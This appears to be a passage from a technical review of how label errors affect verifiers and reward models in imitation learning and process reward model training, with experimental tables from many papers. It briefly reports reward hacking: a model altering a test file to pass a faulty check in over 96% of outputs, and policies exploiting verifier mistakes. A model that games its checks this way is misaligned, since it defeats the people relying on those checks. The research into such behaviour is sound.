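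Most audits also examine a fixed set of outputs, while the policy keeps changing during reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak generators, but only 17% of those from strong ones. It also wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49% in the hardest quarter.

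## Experiments with verifiers trained to tell expert outputs from model outputs

Researchers in simulated control and robotics labelled outputs by source years before developers did the same with language models. The clearest experiments on the resulting label errors come from those fields, because researchers can use a simulator to check whether an attempt succeeded.

### Adversarial imitation

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains an agent from an expert's demonstrations without a hand-written reward. It alternates between training two networks. The policy attempts the task, and a discriminator, which acts as the verifier, estimates the probability $D$ that an attempt came from the expert. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a version in which the discriminator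 receives an instruction $c$ and a trajectory $\tau$, the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt. Its loss is

$$L_D = E_{\text{agent}}\left[-\log(1-D(c,\tau))\right] + E_{\text{expert}}\left[-\log D(c,\tau)\right]$$

The discriminator is trained with cross-entropy, with the label 1 for every expert attempt and 0 for every agent attempt. The policy's reward is $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the attempt is the expert's, so the reward is high when $D$ is high.

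At first the agent acts almost at random and nearly always fails, so the labels are accurate. As it improves, successful attempts enter the negative set. Suppose the discriminator trains on equal numbers of expert and agent attempts, and the agent's successes look just like the expert's. The formula for two separate samples then gives a success the score $1/(1+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the agent's success rate. The reward for a success falls from 2.4 when the agent succeeds 10% of the time to 0.75 when it succeeds 90% of the time. The reward for a recognisable failure stays close to zero, so in theory a success still gets a higher reward than a failure.

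Demonstrations are limited, and a discriminator can lower its loss further by memorising them or by learning incidental features of the expert's data. Żołna and colleagues point out that once the agent is perfect, nothing else distinguishes its data from the expert's. A success that lacks those features may then receive as little reward as a failure.

### Removing successes from the negatives

The experiments used BabyAI, a simulated grid world where an agent sees the 7 × 7 cells in front of it and follows written instructions. In GoToLocal, the agent has to reach a named object, such as a yellow key. In PickupLoc, it has to pick up an object described partly by its location, and in PutNextLocal, it has to put one object next to another. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded more than 99% of the time.

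Behavioural cloning (supervised training on the expert's actions) needed between 125,000 and 354,000 demonstrations to solve each of the three tasks. Given the same number for each task, GAIL fell short on all three, reaching between 94.9% and 98.7%.

To test whether mislabelled successes were responsible, they built an oracle filter that uses the simulator's true reward to remove successful attempts from the discriminator's negatives. The filter changes nothing else, and the policy never receives the true reward. The table shows success rates with one eighth and one sixty-fourth of the demonstrations. Its last row is for a second method, described below.

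| Training method | GoToLocal, 1/8 | GoToLocal, 1/64 | PickupLoc, 1/8 | PickupLoc, 1/64 | PutNextLocal, 1/8 | PutNextLocal, 1/64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 90.8% | 67.3% | 95.9% | 65.2% | 77.9% | 26.8% |
| GAIL | 86.6% | 52.3% | 90.4% | 60.4% | 80.8% | 26.9% |
| GAIL with oracle filter | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.2% | 93.1% | 66.7% |
| Wrong-instruction negatives | 99.7% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 96.5% | 99.6% | 98.2% |

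With the smallest demonstration set, the filter nearly doubled the success rate on GoToLocal. Żołna and colleagues report an overall gain of at least an order of magnitude in sample efficiency, by which they mean eight times fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning. They also write that the filter solved every task at that size, but it met their own 99% standard on only two of the three. On PutNextLocal it reached 93.1%, and 97.4% with the full set.

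The filter helped most when demonstrations were scarce, as one would expect if memorisation is the cause. On a simpler task with one fixed instruction, to go to a red ball, the filter raised success from 78.5% to 99.7% with the smallest set of demonstrations, but only from 99.4% to 99.8% with the largest.

It is unclear why the filter did less well on PutNextLocal. One possible reason is that it removes mislabelled examples but still leaves every positive coming from the expert and every negative from the agent. Behaviour specific to the agent therefore still predicts the label 0, and the agent's successes share that behaviour.

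### Negatives built from the wrong instruction

An oracle filter is only a diagnostic tool, since a developer who can detect success could reward it directly. The team's practical method doesn't require detecting success. It replaces a trajectory's instruction with another drawn at random and labels the new pair 0. For example, an agent that correctly went to the yellow key has almost certainly failed to put the green ball next to the red key, so the label is nearly always right, however good the agent becomes.

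The method has two weaknesses. The discriminator may recognise a false pair from the first observation alone, for example because the instruction names an object that is not in the room. It is also never trained on the agent's attempts paired with their real instructions, so the agent may find behaviour that the discriminator scores too high. Żołna and colleagues therefore added a second discriminator, trained to tell complete expert demonstrations from ones cut off before the task was finished. On the smallest PutNextLocal set, this addition raised success from 91.4% to 98.2%.

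Another variant drew the mismatched trajectories from the expert instead of the agent. Both classes then come from the same source, so the discriminator can't use the expert's incidental marks to tell them apart. But it also never sees the agent's trajectories in training. On the full PutNextLocal set, this version reached 53.1% by itself, far below ordinary GAIL, and 99.6% with the second discriminator added.

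Another variant restores the naive labels by adding a discriminator that ignores the instruction and labels every agent attempt as 0. With the smallest sets, this cut the success rate of the basic wrong-instruction method from 91.4% to 59.4% on PutNextLocal and from 90.3% to 64.2% on GoToLocal, but it did no harm with the full sets.

The same trick can be used with language models, because a solution to one problem is normally wrong for another. Pairing the notebook solution with a question about train times would give a negative example that is certainly wrong, but a verifier could spot it from the topic alone. A more useful mismatch would keep the story and change a number. If the customer buys five notebooks instead of three, the answer 18 is wrong, and the verifier can only tell by checking the arithmetic.

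### Treating attempts as unlabeled

Xu and Denil kept all the agent's attempts but treated them as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures, rather than labeling them all wrong. They treated the expert's demonstrations as examples of success. They therefore replaced the GAIL loss with the non-negative positive-unlabeled loss, which subtracts the part of the "wrong" class's loss that comes from successes and keeps the remainder from falling below a set minimum.

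The experiments used three simulated tasks. One is a standard benchmark in which a two-legged figure walks forward. In the other two, a robot arm lifts a banana-shaped object or stacks a red cube on a blue one. The discriminator worked from camera images, where it can easily find irrelevant differences. The policy received exact positions, so that any difference in results would come from the reward. Walking and lifting had 50 demonstrations each, and stacking had 200.

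All methods came close to the expert at walking. On lifting, plain GAIL failed from the start. A version with heavy image augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) did learn, but the positive-unlabeled version learned faster and came close to the expert. On stacking, the discriminator in augmented GAIL began to overfit after 10 million steps. The positive-unlabeled version did much better than augmented GAIL but did not reach the best possible performance.

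Xu and Denil also tested the discriminators during the lifting runs on expert demonstrations withheld from training. The GAIL discriminator kept classifying its training demonstrations as successes but accepted fewer and fewer of the withheld ones, because it had learned to recognise particular recordings. The positive-unlabeled discriminator accepted all the training and withheld demonstrations throughout, rejected nearly all known failures, and accepted more of the agent's attempts as the agent improved.

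In another test, the other objects on the table had different shapes in the demonstrations than in training, so the background alone was enough to tell the two apart. The positive-unlabeled version still did better than GAIL.

The loss requires a class prior, here the share of successes among the agent's stored attempts. Xu and Denil chose it by hyperparameter search and held it fixed. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. The discriminator classified everything as a failure at much lower values and everything as a success at much higher ones. They acknowledge that a fixed value is not strictly correct, because the true share rises as the policy improves, and they suggest a schedule or a running estimate. Searching for the value that gives the best policy also requires some measure of true success, which the method is otherwise meant to do without.

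### Naive labels that worked

Choudhury's InversePRM applied labelling by source to language-model agents and did well without any correction for label noise. Choudhury tested it on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks with commands such as "go to shelf 1". The expert, an 8-billion-parameter model, supplied 10,000 demonstrations, and the learner had 3 billion parameters. Each iteration adds the learner's latest actions to the negatives, retrains the verifier and then updates the learner against it by reinforcement learning. The comparison method, AgentPRM, trained the same starting policy with true outcome rewards and no expert.

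| Policy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 63.4% |
| Starting policy | 64.9% |
| InversePRM, first iteration | 82.8% |
| InversePRM, second iteration | 86.6% |
| AgentPRM, first, second and third iterations | 73.9%, 85.8%, 88.1% |
| Expert | 91.0% |

If the starting policy succeeded as often in training as in the test, about 65% of the first set of negative labels were wrong because they were given to successful attempts. That error rate is higher than most of those found in the audits, yet the policy gained 18 points.

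InversePRM could outperform supervised fine-tuning even if its labels were harmful. Choudhury attributes the gap between them to practice in the environment, arguing that a fine-tuned model cannot recover once it strays from the expert's path. Measuring the harm would require repeating the run without the successful attempts among the negatives, as Żołna and colleagues did.

Two features of the set-up probably made the noise less damaging, though. Each label applies to a single action, and a successful attempt can include poor actions. The starting policy took 14.9 actions per task, against the expert's 11.9, so some of its actions in successful attempts were wasted and deserved a low score. ALFWorld's commands are also short and fixed, so when the expert and the learner both type "go to shelf 1" in the same situation, the command contains no stylistic clue to its source. The action ends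 up with a middling score, which is still higher than a pointless action's. The reasoning text that accompanies each command leaves more room for such clues.

The policy update helped too. It compared two responses to the same situation and favoured the higher-scoring one, so a uniform drop in the scores of correct actions would not have mattered. It also kept each new policy close to the previous one, which limits how far the policy can exploit the verifier's mistakes.

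In the second iteration the labels should have been worse, because the negatives included attempts by a policy that completed 82.8% of its tasks. Success still rose by 3.8 points, which suggests that the extra noise did not stop learning, but this is a gain of about five of the 134 test tasks and could be due to chance. Success on tasks that involve two objects rose from 35.3% to 64.7%, while success on three of the six task types fell slightly. Choudhury describes performance as saturating at this point, which may be because the labels got worse or because the policy was already near the expert's level.

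### A critic that can declare a tie

RARO, a method from Cai and colleagues, trains one language model both as a policy that answers questions and as a critic that judges answers. In the simplest version, the critic reads a single answer and classifies it as written by the expert or the policy. The policy gets a reward of 1 if the critic labels its answer "expert" and 0 otherwise. Once the policy's answers are as good as the expert's, the critic can do no better than chance, so equally good answers get 1 or 0 at random. The researchers found that this late-stage noise made training unstable.

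In RARO, the critic compares an expert answer with a policy answer to the same question and picks one or declares a tie. Its reward is 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0 for picking the policy's and $\tau_{\text{crit}}$ for a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and $\tau_{\text{pol}}$ for a tie.

A critic that is right with probability $p$ when it picks an answer receives an average reward of $p$, so it should declare a tie whenever $p$ is below $\tau_{\text{crit}}$, the reward for a tie. Cai and colleagues tried values of $\tau_{\text{crit}}$ from 0.52 to 0.60. When two answers are indistinguishable, $p$ is 0.5, so the critic gets a slightly higher average reward for declaring a tie than for guessing. The policy then receives a fixed reward instead of a random one. If the critic declared a tie between the expert's notebook solution and the weak model's 4 + 4 + 4, the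 weak model would get credit for a correct answer that labelling by source counts as wrong.

Allowing ties does not remove the critic's incentive to judge by style, because identifying the expert still earns the highest reward. A critic that could recognise the expert's phrasing 70% of the time would earn more by picking an answer than by declaring a tie, even when both answers are right. The design limits this by showing the critic only the answers, not the policy's reasoning. In mathematics, seeing the expert's answer alongside the policy's also lets the critic compare the two much as a matching program would.

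Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time on DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The full method reached 41.3% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 38.6% without the tie option and to 36.9% without the pairwise comparison. The single-answer critic cannot declare a tie, so the 36.9% probably reflects the loss of both features. Each figure has a standard deviation of 1.9 points from resampling the test set, so the evidence for the tie option alone is rather weak.

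The largest drop, to 35.4%, came from removing a store of old policy answers that supplied half the critic's training pairs. Without it, the policy cycled through a few exploits that the critic could no longer detect. Keeping the old answers helped even though some of them must have been correct.

The next table compares RARO with reinforcement learning on a true correctness reward and with the best method that used no checker. In Countdown, the model must combine four whole numbers to make 24.

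| Task and model size | Best other method without a checker | RARO | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The critic learned something about correctness as well as authorship. During training, it always compared an expert answer with a policy answer. After training, it judged knockout tournaments among 16 of the policy's own answers to each DeepMath question, so it could not rely on authorship. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6% for the smallest model and from 49.1% to 57.9% for the middle one.

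### Choosing which outputs to contrast

According to Cai and colleagues, *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) showed that a classifier trained on expert demonstrations, without adversarial training, can be an effective reward model for best-of-N selection. But the paper dealt with general alignment and did not test hard reasoning tasks or train the policy and classifier together. The choice of negatives matters more in those conditions, because many of a capable policy's outputs are correct.

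In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sort outputs by correctness before contrasting them. They train a process reward model on solutions by an expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on the policy's own attempts at the same mathematics and coding problems. A checker marks each attempt's final answer. Failed attempts become negatives, as under the oracle filter, while correct ones join the expert's solutions as positives. Early experiments without this sorting were unstable.

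Relabeling correct attempts as positives goes further than the oracle filter. Both classes now contain the policy's writing, so its style no longer reveals the label. The method needs a checker during training, but not step labels. Wu and colleagues found that the finished verifier could train a new policy on other problems without an outcome reward, with results close to those of training on true outcomes.

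In an ablation with a 3-billion-parameter policy, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 33.5% with correct attempts as positives and 31.7% without. Reinforcement learning on outcomes alone, with no process reward, also gave 31.7%. The difference is fragile because most of it comes from the AIME 2024 competition, which has only 30 problems. The version with correct attempts as positives solved three of them, and the other version solved one. On the other four benchmarks, the averages are 39.4% and 38.9%. It is also unclear from the description whether the weaker version discarded the correct attempts or counted them as negatives. Only the second would measure the harm from labeling correct model outputs as wrong.

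*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses neither an expert nor a checker. One model answers each question 32 times, and the most common answer is presumed correct. The same model is then trained to verify solutions. Its positive examples are solutions that reach the most common answer, and its negative example is one that reaches the least common answer. Because the same model wrote all of these solutions, the label can't be inferred from authorship.

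These labels can still be wrong. If most attempts at the notebook problem gave 30 and only one gave the correct answer, 18, the correct solution would become the negative example. To catch such cases, the method drops a question from training unless the verifier approves the majority answer more often than not. For one small model, Pan and colleagues report that the presumed answers were right about 75% of the time early in training and 88% at the end.

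The method also uses equal numbers of verification attempts for the two classes. Minority answers can easily outnumber majority ones on a hard question. With three negatives for every positive, a verifier that rejected everything would match its training labels 75% of the time, and reinforcement learning could converge on that behavior. With equal numbers, the same verifier would match its labels only half the time.

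Verification accuracy improved in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On the MATH500 problems, for example, it rose from 54.0% to 86.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The verifiers did not simply learn to reject every answer. On AIME 2024, the hardest benchmark, the smallest model's first answers were right 9.8% of the time, so rejecting all of them would have been about 90% accurate. Its verifier was 48.9% accurate, so it still accepted many wrong answers.

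### Whether matching the expert is the goal

Defenders of labelling by source can object that none of these labels are errors. In adversarial imitation, a label of 0 means only that the policy produced the output, and the goal is to match the expert. Cai and colleagues derive their critic's training from this goal, as a way to maximise the probability the policy assigns to expert answers. If the expert is always right, a policy that matches the expert perfectly is always right too. On this view, a correct solution in a form experts rarely use should score low, because the policy produces it more often than experts do.

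The argument holds for a perfect match with unlimited demonstrations, but it does not describe what happened in the experiments. Xu and Denil found that GAIL's discriminator accepted withheld demonstrations less readily than the ones it trained on, so it was not measuring resemblance to the expert in general. Removing the labels on successful attempts raised success on GoToLocal from 52.3% to 99.5%, which shows that those labels were harmful.

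Tasks with many correct answers test the argument further, because the expert demonstrates only a few of them. Having many correct answers is no obstacle if the critic can check them. In Countdown, for example, several expressions often make 24, and RARO came within 3.3 points of training on true correctness. Checking an expression takes only a little arithmetic, so the critic can recognise a correct answer that looks nothing like the expert's.

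There is no such check for poetry. With GPT-5 as the judge, RARO's largest model won 25.0% of comparisons against the expert poems, while the best alternative won 5.9%, so the critic's signal was useful. But the rewards oscillated during training, and Cai and colleagues leave open whether this came from several equally good styles or from harmful instability. A critic that sees one expert poem per prompt has little basis for judging whether a poem that differs from it is also worse.

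Before a policy fully matches the expert's outputs, it may copy the features that are easiest to copy. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to repair faulty programs, using human repairs as demonstrations. When the discriminator supplied the only reward, the model learned to make small edits, as people do, but fixed no more bugs than before. The researchers conclude that small edits are visible in a demonstration, while correctness is only implicit. By contrast, RARO's critic raised accuracy without a checker, perhaps because it reasons before giving a verdict and can compare the output with the expert's answer. Without the reasoning, RARO's accuracy on DeepMath fell to 35.9%.

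Damani's team keeps the two goals separate. Its method multiplies a correctness reward, which is 1 or 0, by the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the output:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot D$$

A wrong output gets no reward, however human it looks. The discriminator $D$ affects the reward only for outputs that pass the correctness check, so it needs only correct policy outputs as negatives, which are the examples the oracle filter removes. Labeling these outputs 0 causes no confusion here, because the separate check decides correctness and $D$ only ranks correct outputs by how human they look.

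With this reward, bug-fixing accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed close in size to human repairs. A model trained on correctness alone was about as accurate but tended to rewrite whole programs.

The product also helped when the check was faulty. In a version of Countdown where the model could cheat by altering the test file, training on the faulty check alone led to cheating in more than 96% of outputs. With the discriminator added, the rate was about 1%, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator, which scores outputs by source, classified it as typical of the model and lowered its reward.

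The discriminator was still prone to superficial cues. In a story-writing task, a version that read the full text relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead of the full text made training steadier and raised the reward for story quality.

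## Experiments that correct step labels in process reward models

A process reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels gets its mistaken negatives from a different source than a discriminator does. A step is labeled 0 because a completer failed to reach the correct answer from it, regardless of where the step came from. Several research groups have tried to correct or avoid these mistaken labels and measured the resulting verifiers. Their methods change the label values, the choice of examples, the training loss, or how wrong steps are produced.

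### What changing only the labels does

Most of these projects test their verifiers on ProcessBench, the benchmark with human-marked first mistakes. As Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, explain, its score combines two accuracies. Let $a$ be the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier locates the first mistake exactly, and $b$ the share of correct solutions in which it accepts every step. The score is their harmonic mean:

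$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A verifier that accepts everything has $b = 1$ but $a = 0$, so it scores zero. Wrongly rejecting correct steps lowers $b$ and can also lower $a$, because a verifier that rejects a correct step before the real mistake gets the mistake's location wrong. The values of $a$ and $b$ below are plain averages over the benchmark's four problem sets, while published F1 scores average the four sets' F1 values.

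Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team ran the most direct comparison of labels. They trained one verifier on the Monte Carlo labels for their 860,000 solutions, another on their 72B judge's labels for the same solutions, and a third on PRM800K's human labels.

| Training labels | Solutions | First mistake located ($a$) | Correct solutions accepted ($b$) | F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
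| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 31% | 65% | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 31% | 97% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human | 264,000 | 42% | 90% | 56.5 | 64.9% |

When the judge's labels replaced the Monte Carlo labels, the verifier rejected 3% of correct solutions instead of 35%, and its average location accuracy did not change. The effect was largest on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, where false negative labels should be most common, the verifier trained on Monte Carlo labels rejected 59% of correct solutions. On the easy GSM8K problems, the Monte Carlo labels worked better overall because the judge had overlooked many mistakes.

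In a second experiment, the same team varied how many of the eight continuations had to succeed for a step to count as correct. Results on both ProcessBench and best-of-8 selection worsened as the threshold rose from one to seven. A higher threshold changes some labels from correct to incorrect, which removes false positives but adds false negatives. On these data, adding false negatives evidently hurt more than removing false positives helped.

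Little of this shows up in best-of-8 selection. The three verifiers scored within one point of each other, and the one trained on Monte Carlo labels beat the one trained on human labels, the opposite of what one would expect. None beat a simple majority vote among the eight answers (66.2%). The Qwen team's explanation is that policies often reach a right answer through flawed reasoning. Because best-of-8 selection is scored on the final answer, it penalizes a verifier for catching the flaw and rewards it for overlooking the flaw. Small differences in best-of-N accuracy are therefore weak evidence about step labels.

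### Rescaling by the difficulty of the question

SCAN, the method of Ding and colleagues, needs reference answers but no outside judge. A model attempts each question 64 or 128 times, and the share of right answers gives its success rate on the question, $s_q$. Right answers to questions with a high $s_q$ become positive examples without any check of their steps. For wrong answers, the same model acts as completer and writes eight continuations from each step in turn, stopping at the first step from which all eight fail. That step gets a 0. The two steps before it get a soft label,

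$$\hat y_t = \min\left(\frac{c_t}{s_q},\, 1\right)$$

where $c_t$ is the share of continuations from step $t$ that succeed. All earlier steps get a 1. If the model solves a question half the time and two of eight continuations from a step succeed, the label is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

The formula has the form of Elkan and Noto's correction, a comparison that Ding and colleagues do not draw themselves. Elkan and Noto divide a score by the chance that a correct example receives a positive label. Here a successful continuation plays the part of the positive label. If a wrong step never led to success, then

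$$c_t = P(\text{success} \mid \text{step correct}) \cdot P(\text{step correct})$$

and dividing by the first factor would give the probability that the step is correct. SCAN estimates that factor with $s_q$. The bare question is a partial solution with no mistakes in it, so it serves as a known positive, much like the held-out positives from which Elkan and Noto estimated their constant. SCAN also estimates a separate factor for each question, so it allows for differences in difficulty that a single constant would miss.

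The estimate assumes that the completer succeeds as often from any correct step as from the bare question. Good steps usually bring the answer closer, so a completer that solves a question 30% of the time may succeed 90% of the time once the right equation is set up. If it succeeds 30% of the time from a wrong step, by detecting the mistake and starting over, that step gets a label of 1. Sampling only eight continuations also adds noise. When $s_q$ is 0.5 and a correct step has the same success rate, the rescaled label averages 0.86 because the cap at 1 keeps lucky draws from offsetting unlucky ones. An unscaled soft label would average 0.5.

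Rescaling cannot fix the most damaging kind of label error. If all eight continuations from a correct step fail, its score is zero, and dividing zero by any number leaves it at zero, so the step is still labeled wrong. Compared with ordinary hard labels, the soft labels can only lower a target. They address false positives just before the predicted mistake, where Ding and colleagues found that completers tend to place the error too late. SCAN guards against false negatives mainly by leaving out questions with a low $s_q$.

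Because of that choice, the verifier never trains on questions the completer rarely solves, and it rejects many correct solutions to hard problems. The larger SCAN verifier accepted 91% of correct GSM8K solutions but 48% of correct OlympiadBench solutions. A verifier trained from the same base model on PRM800K's human labels accepted 95% and 87%, respectively. Both training sets drew on problems from MATH, so the source of the questions does not explain the gap. The SCAN verifier still had the higher F1, 59.1 compared with 56.5, because it located more mistakes.

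The SCAN paper's headline result is a rise in F1 from 19.9 to 59.1. The 19.9 is the score of the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, when prompted to criticise solutions, not the score of a verifier trained on uncorrected labels. Training on SCAN's data raised the share of first mistakes the model located from 11% to 53%, but lowered the share of correct solutions it accepted from 94% to 66%.

A fairer test compared two verifiers trained on 100,000 examples each, both with additional supervision from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The verifier trained with SCAN's labels had an F1 of 60.8 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 52.5 and 69.0% for the one trained with ordinary Monte Carlo labels. The two training sets differed in both their labels and their selection of questions, so the test cannot show which difference helped. The same problem affects a check on ProcessBench, where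 SCAN cut the share of solutions whose first mistake was located wrongly from 56.2% to 19.1% for one completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% for another.

SCAN's first 101,000 examples came from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and took about 6% of the inference compute that the usual procedure requires.

### Relabelling the steps a verifier disputes

Xie and colleagues address false positive and false negative labels in separate stages. They began with 128,000 solutions containing about a million steps, each with a hard label based on eight continuations. The first stage targets false positives with the filter from their audit, which here uses a 7-billion-parameter judge to discount continuations that succeed by correcting the step under review.

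The second stage is meant for the false negatives that remain, and it uses no outside information at all. A verifier trained on the filtered labels scores every step in its own training set. Wherever its score $r_t$ differs from the label $\tilde y_t$ by more than a threshold $\delta$, the score replaces the label:

$$\tilde y_t \leftarrow r_t \quad \text{if } |r_t - \tilde y_t| > \delta$$

Training then continues on the revised labels. Xie and colleagues repeat this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For example, a correct step labelled 0 but scored 0.9 is relabelled 0.9. In the last round, the verifier's score replaces any label that differs from it by more than 0.1.

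| Verifier and training labels | First mistake located ($a$) | Correct solutions accepted ($b$) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Monte Carlo | 20% | 71% | 30.4 |
| 7B, filtered | 35% | 72% | 44.3 |
| 7B, filtered and relabelled | 47% | 74% | 57.4 |
| 1.5B, Monte Carlo | 17% | 70% | 26.0 |
| 1.5B, filtered | 26% | 63% | 32.4 |
| 1.5B, filtered and relabelled | 31% | 63% | 39.0 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in locating mistakes. The larger verifier accepted only slightly more correct solutions after both stages than before, even though the second stage is supposed to undo false negatives. The smaller verifier accepted fewer correct solutions than before. Filtering raised its share of wrongly rejected solutions from 30% to 37%, and relabelling did not bring it back down.

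In one of the paper's examples, a problem in base 3, the verifier trained on raw labels gave a correct conversion a score of 40 out of 100. Xie and colleagues present this as a false negative that their method repairs. But the score had already risen to 91 after the filtering stage, which cannot change a label from 0 to 1. Cleaner positive labels may have helped the verifier recognise correct arithmetic in general, though this is only one example.

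Relabelling works when a verifier's scores are more accurate than the labels it was trained on. A verifier can correct labelling mistakes scattered at random, but if the mistakes follow a pattern, it learns the pattern and repeats it in the new labels. In the earlier example with two forms of the same step, a verifier that could use only the form scored repeated addition at 0.06 and multiplication at 0.79. Relabelling would leave the weak model's 500 correct additions at 0. It would also lower the expert's 50 additions from 1 to 0.06, erasing the only accurate labels on correct additions, and raise the weak model's 150 wrong multiplications from 0 to 0.79.

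Xie and colleagues justify the second stage by arguing that little noise remains after filtering, so when a label and a prediction strongly disagree, the label is more often the one that is wrong. Their audit gives this argument limited support, since filtering raised agreement with the human labels only from 67% to 69% of steps for the completer and judge they used. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from errors in the human labels. Still, F1 rose in every round of relabelling, which would be surprising if the verifier had mostly been reinforcing its mistakes. The paper reports no run that trains for the extra rounds on unchanged labels, so part of the gain could come from longer training.

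The next table gives best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems, for policies of different sizes with the 7B verifiers. "Single answer" means one answer generated by always taking the most probable next token.

| Policy size | Single answer | Majority vote | Monte Carlo labels | Filtered | Filtered and relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 59.8% | 66.3% | 60.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% |
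| 7B | 68.8% | 72.1% | 70.1% | 71.2% | 73.0% |
| 14B | 72.7% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| 32B | 77.9% | 75.1% | 69.7% | 75.1% | 76.5% |

For the two larger policies, selecting answers with the uncorrected verifier gave worse results than taking a single answer. Correcting the labels recovered between three and seven points. The corrected verifier matched majority voting for the 14B policy, but did worse than majority voting for the smallest policy and worse than a single answer for the largest.

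### Filtering and rechecking

Developers can also discard doubtful labels. The Qwen team's agreement filter keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agree on which step contains the first mistake, or agree that there is none. Few false negatives should survive, since the completer and the judge would both have to reject the same correct step. They are more likely to share false positives, where both accept the same wrong step, especially on olympiad problems.

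A verifier trained on the 40% of solutions that passed the filter did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. So in this test, filtering reduced the amount of training data needed but brought no clear gain over using the judge alone. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed.

The benefit may grow with scale. The team filtered three million examples down to 1.5 million and used them to train its final 7B verifier. The verifier located 63% of first mistakes, accepted 89% of correct solutions and reached an F1 of 73.5, well above every other 7B verifier discussed so far. In best-of-8 selection it scored 67.6%, against 66.2% for majority voting. The comparison doesn't include a verifier trained on 1.5 million examples with the judge's labels alone, so it is unknown how much the filter contributed to that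 result.

Hard and soft Monte Carlo labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better on both tests afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had hidden the difference, since the low targets that soft labels give to correct steps matter more once most of the other errors are gone.

Agreement filters tend to discard hard questions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReARTeR*, try to keep some of them. Their system answers questions that require several Wikipedia searches, using a process reward model to choose among candidate steps. When five attempts at a question all fail, a stronger model, GPT-4o, replaces the original generator. They remove a question from the training set only if its attempts still all fail or if they all succeed. GPT-4o can show that a step was sound when the original model could not build on it, so the method directly targets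 false negatives. Like any stronger completer, GPT-4o may also add false positives.

ReARTeR's labeling rule works against that aim, because it labels a step 1 only if more than half of its continuations succeed. With five continuations, a correct step from which the model succeeds 40% of the time gets a 0 in 68% of cases. If one success were enough, it would get a 0 in 8% of cases.

In the reported test, replacing the whole data recipe with ordinary Monte Carlo labelling lowered average accuracy on four question sets, as judged by GPT-4o, from 47.2% to 45.1% with GPT-4o mini as the generator and from 38.4% to 36.0% with Llama 3.1 8B. The full recipe also includes a binary search for the first mistake and the removal of uninformative questions, so the effect of the stronger generator alone is unknown. There is no test of step-error detection.

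*DC-W2S* (2026) combines judges and continuations in biology, where reliable labels for intermediate steps are particularly hard to get. One of its questions is whether suppressing the gene ABCF1 in a liver cell line affects the expression of the gene ARCN1. When the answer is yes or no, a completer that guesses at random has a 99.6% chance of being right at least once in eight tries, so hard Monte Carlo labeling will mark almost every step correct. Agreement with a judge is therefore more useful there than in mathematics. The method sorts the combined labels into four patterns by consensus, then applies "anchored training", which acts on both whole solutions and single labels.

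### Training on counts of successes

Suppose that none of 16 continuations from a step succeeds. A soft label records this as 0, as if the success rate were known exactly. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, instead train the verifier to predict the count. For each step their model, BetaPRM, puts out a mean success rate $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which expresses how sure it is of that mean. Together they define a beta distribution over the true success rate, with parameters $\alpha = \mu\kappa$ and $\beta = (1-\mu)\kappa$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of seeing $K$ successes in $N$ continuations:

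$$P(K \mid N, \alpha, \beta) = \binom{N}{K}\frac{B(K+\alpha,\; N-K+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. A further penalty discourages high concentration when the mean disagrees with the observed share.

Using counts changes little by itself, because as $\kappa$ grows, the loss approaches $N$ times the ordinary cross-entropy on the soft label, plus a constant. The difference comes from letting the verifier predict a low $\kappa$ when it is uncertain. If it predicts a mean of 0.5 with a very high concentration for a step, 16 failures out of 16 give a loss of 11.1. With the same mean and $\kappa = 2$, every count from 0 to 16 is equally likely and the loss is only 2.8. A surprising zero therefore affects the verifier much less when it has predicted a low $\kappa$.

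Sampling more continuations from each step reduces label errors caused by chance, but not those caused by a weak completer. If the completer can never reach the correct answer from a correct step, its true success rate from that step is zero, and more continuations only increase the verifier's confidence that the step is wrong.

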